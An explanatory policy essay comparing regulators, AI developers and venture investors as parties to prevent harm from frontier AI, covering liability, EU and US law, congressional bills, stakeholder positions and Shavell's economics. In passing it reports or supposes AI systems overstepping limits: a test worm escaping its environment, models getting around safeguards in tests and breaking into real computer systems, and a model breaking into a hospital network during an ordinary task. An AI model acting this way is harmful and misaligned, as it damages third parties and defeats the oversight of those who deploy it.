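# Regulators, Startups and Venture Investors: Who Should Prevent Harms from Advanced AI

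## What regulators, developers and investors can each do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer expert questions in most fields and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A criminal can also use one to break into a bank's systems, a terrorist might get its help with a weapon, and a model working alone can do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Governments, the companies that build the models and the investors who fund those companies each have some power to prevent such harm, but they disagree about who should use it.

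A developer is a company of any size that trains an AI model. A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers, such as the European Commission or the attorney general of California. A venture investor is a fund that buys shares in young private companies, expecting a few large successes to cover the losses from the many that fail.

### Six tasks

Preventing harm from advanced AI involves finding hazards, setting rules, checking that companies comply, deciding whether to release a model, responding to incidents and paying for any harm. These six jobs can be divided among several parties, and debates about regulation versus self-regulation are often about only one or two of them.

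| Task | Regulator | Developer | Venture investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Test models in a government laboratory; demand documents | Test its own models during training and before release | Ask for test results before buying shares; hire an expert to read them |
| Setting rules | Write binding standards, with penalties | Write a safety policy for itself; agree on standards with rivals | Put conditions in the investment contract |
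| Checking compliance | Inspect; license outside auditors | Audit itself; hire an outside auditor | Read the company's reports; question managers at board meetings |
| Deciding on release | Approve, delay or forbid | Release, hold back or limit access | Vote through a director; veto, if the contract allows it |
| Responding to incidents | Collect reports, warn others, order a shutdown | Switch the model off, repair it, tell the people affected | Push for repairs; help to replace the managers |
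| Paying for harm | Fine the company; decide when victims can sue | Pay damages until its money runs out | Lose its stake and nothing more; insist that the company buys insurance |

The developer can do something about every row of the table, and can act sooner than anyone else, because it has the model, the logs and the engineers. But it may lack the motive, since a precaution can reduce sales and outsiders often cannot tell whether the company took it. A regulator can compel an unwilling company to act, but it has to learn about the technology first, usually from that same company. An investor's power is greatest before it invests and shrinks afterwards.

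Lawyers divide measures into those that act before harm (*ex ante*) and those that act after it (*ex post*). The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, classes licensing and pre-release testing as preventive and incident reporting as responsive. Lawsuits have elements of both, since they compensate victims and the threat of them makes companies careful. Prevention is most valuable when the harm can't be undone, but it requires somebody to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. Developers pay for compliance with preventive rules and tend to pass the cost on to customers, whereas a victim who has to sue bears the loss until a court decides. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an effective system will probably need some of each approach, and most of the disagreement is over the proportions.

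### Externality, liability and the forms of self-governance

Suppose a company sells a model that writes code, and a thief uses it to empty the bank accounts of people who never bought anything from the company. Their loss is an externality, a cost to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so a company that looks only at those accounts will spend too little on preventing it.

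Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is one way to put the cost back on the company that caused it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company whose researchers test whether a new model can write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and damages property around the world. Under negligence, the ordinary American standard, the company would pay if it had failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it would pay even if it had taken all due care. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and are reluctant to add to it.

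Liability has several weaknesses. The victim has to trace the loss back through a user and a model to something the developer did, and someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can take years, and most end in a settlement, which leaves no ruling for the next court to follow. A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a startup worth $50 million causes $2 billion of damage, the last $1.95 billion makes no difference to its owners. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and the problem is central to Steven Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation would be the better choice if a country could have only one of the two, but that liability is a useful stopgap and supplement. They see a role for liability partly because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to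 serve the firms it oversees. Lobbyists can influence one agency more easily than they can influence courts in fifty states.

Self-governance means rules that a company or an industry sets and enforces on itself. A typical example is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer might promise to test each new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has this ability. Unless a law requires the policy, it is voluntary, and the company can rewrite or drop it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Under the accord, six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI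 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so a plaintiff can use norms that companies wrote for themselves as evidence against them.

A self-regulatory organization is a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American stockbrokers. It examines brokers, fines them and can expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

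Co-regulation is broader. Government sets the goals and checks the results, while private bodies write or apply the detailed rules. One example is the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a Commerce Department official would license private "independent verification organizations", and each of the biggest developers would have to retain one. The verifier would be a third-party auditor, an outside body that checks whether a company does what a rule or promise requires, but the company it was judging would pay its fee. The drafters evidently saw this conflict of interest, because the bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

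### How venture funding works

A venture fund's managers raise money from backers such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, usually for about ten years, and choose which companies to invest it in. The managers commonly take around 2% of the fund each year as a fee and 20% of the profits, and the backers get the rest.

A hypothetical but fairly typical $200 million venture fund puts $10 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve fail and return nothing, seven return their $10 million, and one returns $500 million. The fund ends with $570 million, but without the one big success it would have lost most of its money. So managers look for companies that could grow fiftyfold, and they expect to write off many of the others. The fund loses the same $10 million whether a failed company closes quietly or disables a hospital network as it fails.

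That last fact follows from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Courts rarely set the rule aside, but they may do so when, for instance, the owners have used the company to commit fraud.

Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a small "seed" round and moving on to larger ones with letters (Series A, Series B and so on), often a year or two apart. In each round the company and the new investors agree on a price. If they value the company at $40 million and a fund adds $10 million, the fund owns a fifth of a company now worth $50 million. The fund normally receives preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' common shares lack. The main one is the right to be paid first, so if a buyer later takes the company for $8 million, the fund gets all of it and the founders get nothing. Preferred shares also usually come with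 a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above the fund's own. The investor who leads the round often gets a seat on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive.

An investor who wanted a safety condition would have several places to put it:

- **In the fund's own agreement.** A pension fund can decline to back a manager who does not screen for dangerous products.
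- **In the checks before investing.** The fund can ask for test results and a record of past incidents, and can walk away.
- **In the contract.** The company can promise a yearly outside audit, or the fund can pay in instalments and release the second only after the audit. The parties can also add "releasing a model above a certain capability without outside testing" to the list of decisions that need the fund's consent.
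- **On the board.** A director can demand reports and vote against a release.
- **At the next round.** The fund can refuse to invest again, which other investors will notice.

None of this needs a new law, but it does need bargaining power, since a founder with three offers can take the one without the clause. The investor's share also shrinks as the company sells new shares to others. A fund that starts with 20% and doesn't invest in three later rounds, each of which sells a fifth of the company, ends with about 10%. Directors also owe their legal duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. Public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are a partial exception because their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

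### Small startups, large laboratories and public companies

People use "startup" for firms that have little in common. A small startup may have a few dozen staff and a few million dollars. It usually builds its product on a frontier model rented from a larger developer rather than training its own. It can deploy that product carelessly, but it has little control over what the underlying model can do.

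Large laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic also grew on private money, but they raise billions of dollars at a time, so an ordinary venture fund buys only a small stake. Their larger backers include technology companies that also sell them computing power and earn more when the laboratories train more.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are public companies, so venture investors have no part in them. Securities law requires such companies to tell shareholders about serious risks to the business, and shareholders can put proposals to a vote. But the founders of both companies hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else.

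Investors have the most influence over small companies, but the most capable models belong mostly to companies over which a single fund has little influence. Early investors may still matter a good deal, because some future frontier laboratory is a small company today, and its first investors will have a say that later ones will not.

### The law in Europe

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

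Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million, an amount that could put a small laboratory out of business but would barely affect a large one.

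Under new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little US case law on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was no, except where it is part of a physical object.

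### The law in the American states

The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI safety, but California and New York have passed their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI describes the two laws' requirements as largely similar. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties.

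Both laws define two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that revenue matters only for the "large" category.

A small startup will not cross the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations by accident. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost around $140 million. Newer chips reduce the cost, but most venture-funded firms are still far below the threshold.

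The revenue threshold is the odder of the two, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is, even if it fairly reflects whether the company can afford the paperwork. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

California's and New York's laws require developers to write and publish their own rules and to report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as the states that have enacted frontier AI oversight.

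President Trump tried to block state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for a federal law that would override the state ones. Because an executive order only directs federal agencies, it cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can set one aside, and Congress has not passed the override.

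### The bills in Congress

Three main bills would fill the federal gap, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. That version had three tiers. Every company above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit.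 Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain one of the licensed verifiers. The verifier would assess whether the company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the verifier's judgment. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or for 90 days, renewable, on a full one.

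The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. Trahan's revised bill, released in November, drops that provision and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally sponsoring it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further on model releases. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, though private verifiers would still do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's office announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

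The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, even before the companies use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI development. They call the act the strongest of the three. Its biggest problem is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

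That design also depends on the government's evaluators being independent. The Commerce Department already has a center for AI safety, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft, a step short of a formal bill, followed in early December.

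The state laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act also both put duties on developers but none on the funds that finance them.

There is almost no chance that any of the three will pass this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both houses but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

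## What officials, companies, investors and the public say

President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Many founders and investors agree that government should interfere little. More than twenty other governments disagree, as do some people who have worked on safety at AI labs. Most heads of the largest labs want some form of common rules, though their critics suspect their motives.

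### Leaving safety to the developers

Trump posted his remark after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and he warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives his reasons. He thinks unbridled development is the way to win a race against China and that a patchwork of state rules could stifle the industry.

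Taken literally, the post doesn't argue for self-governance, because a president who is the only guardrail can still intervene. The Trump administration did stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). The best case for Trump's position is probably that officials can act quickly against one dangerous model without a statute that slows down all the safe ones. But developers can't know in advance what will provoke such an order, and another president might never give one. The race argument is also weaker if China regulates too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that Trump was against the idea of regulation but that China was not, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

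David Sacks is a venture investor who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". His main point, as Constantin reports it, is that developers already have reason to be careful without an official telling them to be, because a company that sells a dangerous model will face product liability lawsuits and lose customers.

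Sacks also makes the serious objection that the approval process the laboratories want would replace product liability. Suppose a government office approves a model, and the model then helps a thief empty a thousand bank accounts. If approval protects the developer from lawsuits, the victims get nothing from the developer, and the developer has less reason to look for dangers the office missed.

The discipline that Sacks relies on is mostly missing from American law, because courts there seldom treat software as a product. Europe adopted strict liability in addition to the AI Act, so it is hardly an example of a government that chose lawsuits over rules, although Constantin presents its new liability rules as the choice Sacks recommends.

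The founders and funders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were more interested in the commercial benefits. ABC News describes venture capitalists and founders as ebullient about the White House's approach. Speakers at one crowded event said it would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defense and security. At a panel in a series organized by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), PitchBook researcher Kyle Stanford pointed to a trillion-dollar US defense budget with $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. None of this is relevant to whether developers will prevent harm. The better argument for founders is about what rules cost a small company, and a16z has made it at length elsewhere.

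### Asking for public oversight

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They cite recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards in tests and broke into real computer systems, and warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks.

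They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

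The call has no legal force, and its request to companies for "mandatory" testing cites no law that would compel them. Stanciuc also notes that neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, had signed. The signatories do have some power, since a developer that wants to sell in Germany has to follow European law wherever it trains its models.

Some of the strongest support for binding law comes from former laboratory staff. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the administration's voluntary safety pact gave the companies a lot of freedom and was "no substitute for hard law". He was worried about speed because "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". Three other OpenAI researchers said that week that the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie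 AI safety work". If they are right, a company's safety staff may know about a problem and still be unable to get it fixed.

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, accused the company and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's head of alignment reposted him approvingly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That figure is one person's judgment, but that person's job is to prevent such an outcome. Growing numbers of U.S. lawmakers were calling for new rules after such warnings, according to the Reuters report *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

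In December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates urged Congress to make AI legislation its top priority and proposed a seven-point agenda, according to Auton AI News. The agenda is partly meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Trump also objects to such a patchwork, so support for a single national rule is little indication of how strict a person wants that rule to be.

### The laboratories ask for common rules

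In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument that no company or country can slow things down alone. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement among the staff of bitter rivals was "striking".

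If one laboratory spends three extra months testing a model and its rival does not, the careful laboratory loses customers, and the public is still exposed to the rival's less-tested model. A laboratory that expects this may skip the extra tests, even if all its managers would prefer that every laboratory ran them.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The laboratories would fund it, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory organization. He thinks artificial general intelligence is "probably only a few short years away", which may explain why he favors a body that could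 hire experts at industry salaries and wouldn't have to wait for Congress to build an agency. The obvious worry is that the laboratories would be paying for their own oversight. A government agency oversees FINRA, and the seriousness of this worry would depend largely on whether one also oversaw the AI body.

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development. Sacks objected to two requests he said they had made, the approval process and a waiver from antitrust law. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so two laboratories that agreed to delay their next models could be breaking it, even if safety was their only motive. Sacks replied that the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and that they wanted the waiver "so you can form a cartel".

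The disagreement is over whether a laboratory can realistically slow down by itself. If it can, Sacks is right that Altman and Amodei need nobody's permission. If it can't, telling each company to be careful on its own will achieve very little, and an agreement between them needs either an antitrust waiver or a government that imposes the limit on everyone. Sacks's suspicion of a cartel is still reasonable, because an agreement to delay dangerous models and an agreement to keep prices high can look much the same from outside, and somebody other than the companies would have to check which it was.

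Even laboratories that want a common limit don't agree on how to measure it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Dina reports that Kaplan saw strengths in a closely related measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning teaches it skills such as coding. Pretraining loss has stayed useful for years, while benchmarks become less useful over time, and a laboratory can check it early.

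Kaplan objected to using pretraining loss as a limit because it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning, and because a laboratory can worsen its score without weakening the model. He also argued that a cap would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the riskier path. Using OpenAI's figures, he compared GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876, and o3, with about 0.902. A lower loss means better prediction, so by this measure GPT-4.5 was the stronger model. A legal limit set between the two figures would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 was much better at hard mathematics.

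Six governments and ten companies tried to combine public authority with private expertise in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada and the Netherlands among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the companies. They committed to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive ones, in a common format. The arrangement amounts to co-regulation, but it is voluntary, and neither the US government nor Google was among the first signatories.

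Critics doubt the motives behind all these requests. Some told the Associated Press that the September manifestos looked like attempts to curry favor with investors before the two companies sold shares to the public. Dina mentions two other suspicions, that the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead and that frightening predictions are a form of advertising. A particular executive could have any of these motives, but a rule that helps Anthropic's share price might also prevent accidents.

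### Investors disagree with each other

a16z is the best-known opponent of rules on AI development, but it does not argue that developers should be free of responsibility. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* offers ten principles for deciding who pays when AI causes harm. The central idea is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of it mostly alone. To prevent fraud, a16z argues, a government does better to prosecute fraudsters than to make every toolmaker write an assessment of how somebody might misuse the tool. Such assessments and audits are a small expense for a giant company and a large one for a startup.

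So a court would start by presuming that users are liable for what they ask a model to produce. The victim could sometimes overcome this presumption, for instance by showing that the developer designed the product to do wrong. a16z says this would also protect open-source developers, who can't control what people do with a model they've downloaded.

Other principles would reduce what a developer might have to pay. a16z suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages and barring lawsuits over a product once a set time has passed since its release. It would also have each defendant pay only in proportion to its fault. For example, a court might find a thief 90% responsible and a startup 10% responsible for a $10 million loss. If the thief had vanished, joint and several liability would let the victim collect the whole $10 million from the startup. Under a16z's rule, the startup would pay $1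 million and the victim would lose the other $9 million.

This has some merit, because bankrupting a company over a crime that was mostly someone else's doing seems harsh, and a developer that feared such a judgment might make its model refuse many harmless requests. a16z also wants better-funded enforcement agencies, protection for companies that promptly report their models' failures, and special rules for areas such as medicine and products for children. But liability was supposed to put costs like the missing $9 million back on the people who could have prevented them. The presumption also fits some harms much better than others. It suits a case in which a criminal asks for a phishing email, but if a model breaks into a hospital's network during an ordinary task, no user is guilty.

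a16z's proposal would also weaken the system Sacks recommends, because it would make developers harder to sue, and he wants liability rather than an approval process to keep them careful. Someone can oppose government approval and also want limits on lawsuits, but then most of the pressure to be careful has to come from customers and the companies themselves.

a16z does claim to have a motive for caution. Its funds last ten to twenty years, it says, and an unsafe market that collapses in a public backlash would destroy value for firms like it. That is plausible for disasters that would discredit the whole industry. It is less convincing for harm that falls on strangers and never makes the news, and even in a disaster the careless investor shares the backlash with every other investor.

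Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who runs the venture firm 8VC, opposes the laboratories' campaign for different reasons. He warned in September against "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, which draws on a Reuters report. He was mainly objecting to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI who pay outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. "Safety is a real thing," he said, but he wanted governments to be careful in how they respond to fear. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and said he was proud of it. His stake should gain value if stricter rules entrenched the company, so it at least gives him no reason to exaggerate the danger of an oligopoly.

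Another Anthropic investor took the opposite view on 5 December and called for binding international rules. *Global AI Rules Urged to Prevent Extinction Risk* (Mills, 2026) reports the call but doesn't name the investor, who was almost certainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The BBC's Laura Kuenssberg interviewed Tallinn that weekend. He told her he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI escaped human control. AI is helping to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". He would halt the training of new models and let people keep using the current ones.

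Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, adds that Tallinn asked for a global regulatory framework. Mills attributes several other arguments to the investor, for example that capital moves to countries with laxer rules, but neither Dina nor Faisal reports these, so it's safer not to treat them as Tallinn's. Faisal writes that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and his stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion. A halt to training would presumably cost him a fair part of that.

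Lonsdale and Tallinn own shares in the same company but want nearly opposite things from government, so an investor's holdings are a poor guide to what that investor will say about regulation.

### Eight claims that evidence can test

Much of this debate is about values, such as how much growth a country should give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. The rest depends on the eight claims in the table about how companies and governments behave. The first four support private responsibility, and the last four support regulation.

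| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know their systems best | They find and fix most serious hazards before any outsider does | Outside testers often find serious hazards that the developer missed or ignored |
| Lawsuits and customers make developers careful | Companies that face more liability or fussier customers cause less harm | Victims seldom win damages, and sales hold up after an incident |
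| Government is too slow | Rules are out of date by the time they apply | Regulators act on new hazards before much harm occurs |
| Rules entrench large firms and drive out small ones | Fewer startups enter or find funding after a rule than in similar places without it | Startups do equally well with the rule and without it |
| Others bear the harm | Most losses fall on outsiders, who recover little | Developers and their insurers end up paying for most of it |
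| Competition punishes caution | Companies cut testing when a rival is about to release; careful ones lose business | Careful companies keep or gain customers |
| Promises can be withdrawn | Companies drop commitments once these become expensive | Companies keep expensive commitments for years |
| Auditors chosen by a firm are not independent | The same auditors are more lenient when the audited firm picks and pays them | Their findings don't depend on who picks and pays them |

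Most of these claims are compatible. Developers could know their systems best while outsiders bear most of the harm, and then developers would have too little reason to use what they know. That would be an argument for making them disclose it, and against both leaving them alone and having officials write detailed technical rules. The claim about lawsuits conflicts more directly with the claim that others bear the harm, because a victim who collects full damages no longer bears the loss.

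Robinson's remark about model generations arriving within weeks could support either side. He meant that the danger is close and that voluntary promises won't contain it, but an opponent of regulation could reply that no agency can write a rule in weeks. There is some evidence for that reply. Dina reports that, according to an Anthropic co-founder, most of the company's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, but a company that trained nothing larger than those models would be covered by neither law. This is a good argument against that particular threshold but a weaker one against regulation in general, since a legislature can let an agency update the number.

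The claim that regulation entrenches large companies rests on fixed costs. An audit that costs $1 million a year would take 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million, but only 0.01% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion. The state laws exempt almost every small company, however, so actual rules may not have this effect. If they do, the loss of competition must be weighed against any gain in safety. Fewer frontier developers might also be easier to supervise, though they would be more powerful lobbyists.

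Opponents of regulation sometimes use the claim about auditors too. Constantin reports that Sacks questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. If Sacks is right, a government that relied on private evaluators would have the same problem unless it changed who selects and pays them.

### Opinion surveys

The best comparison of trust in companies and in government is getting old. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they represent people who attend such events, not everyone who works on AI.

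Pew asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies and 62% had little or none in the government. Among the experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. These differences are too small to support an argument for either party. The questions also concerned different jobs, and somebody might trust a company to build a model carefully but not to decide when to stop.

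Despite the distrust of government, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more worried that it would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. These views are compatible, since a person can expect the government to do too little and to do it badly.

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published a newer poll in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Its headline finding fits the views of Tallinn and the 1,200 employees better than Trump's. But people who think AI is developing too fast might want a law, a lawsuit or restraint by companies, and the finding doesn't distinguish among these.

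Poll answers depend heavily on wording. Most people would probably say yes to "Should companies test AI for safety before release?", and fewer to "Should the government be able to delay new AI products?", although one law could both require the tests and allow the delay. Pew also did its polling before Trump's second term and the AI break-ins of 2026, either of which may have changed whom people trust.

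A well-made poll can show whether a law would be popular and refute a politician's claim that nobody wants one, but it can't show whether outside audits catch dangerous models or whether a rule would close startups. Most respondents have never seen an audit, and none can know a rule's future effects. Founders know what compliance costs them, so a survey of a representative sample of companies could be more informative about those costs. The audience at an investor's event isn't representative, and it leaves out any founders whom compliance costs have already put out of business.

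## Economic theory of who should control a risk

Economists who study accidents usually look for the arrangement that minimizes the total cost of harm and of avoiding it. In the simplest case, liability alone achieves this, because a company that must pay for all the harm it causes, and is able to, will buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that under strict liability the court only has to see how much harm occurred. Nobody in government needs to understand the technology. The argument for regulation rests on the ways real companies and courts fall short of these conditions.

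### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) proposes four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The tests carry over easily to AI, although the paper isn't about AI.

Liability works better than rules when the company knows more than officials do about the risk and the cost of reducing it, because liability lets the company choose the precautions. Officials who write precautions into rules will sometimes demand too little and sometimes too much. A small startup that sells an AI receptionist to dentists knows how its product handles patients' records, and no agency could learn as much about thousands of such products. A large laboratory also knows more about its own model than outsiders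 do. But it has no data on disasters that have never happened, and a government may know more about a few of the worst dangers, such as which steps in making a weapon are hard. A law can also require the laboratory to share what it knows.

Liability works less well when the harm could exceed what the company owns. The receptionist startup may have $5 million, enough to pay for a $1 million leak of patients' records but not for anything much worse. A laboratory with $20 billion in the bank can pay for nearly any ordinary accident, but not for a pandemic that a terrorist started with its model's help. Its owners would also lose the value of their shares, which may be many times the cash, so they have more reason to be careful than if they could lose only the cash. But the shares would do little to compensate victims, because they would be worth little once the company was ruined.

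Some companies never face a lawsuit for the harm they do. If victims win in only one case out of four, the company expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, so it takes too little care. A dentist whose database has leaked knows to sue the startup, though it may have closed by then. The laboratory's victims may be strangers who never learn that its model was involved. Courts could in principle multiply damages by four to make up for the other three cases, but this doesn't help when the company can't pay even the original amount.

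Courts also cost little until somebody gets hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. Auditing 5,000 AI startups at $200,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, most of it spent on checking harmless products. Auditing ten large laboratories at $10 million each would cost $100 million and cover most of the models that could cause a catastrophe.

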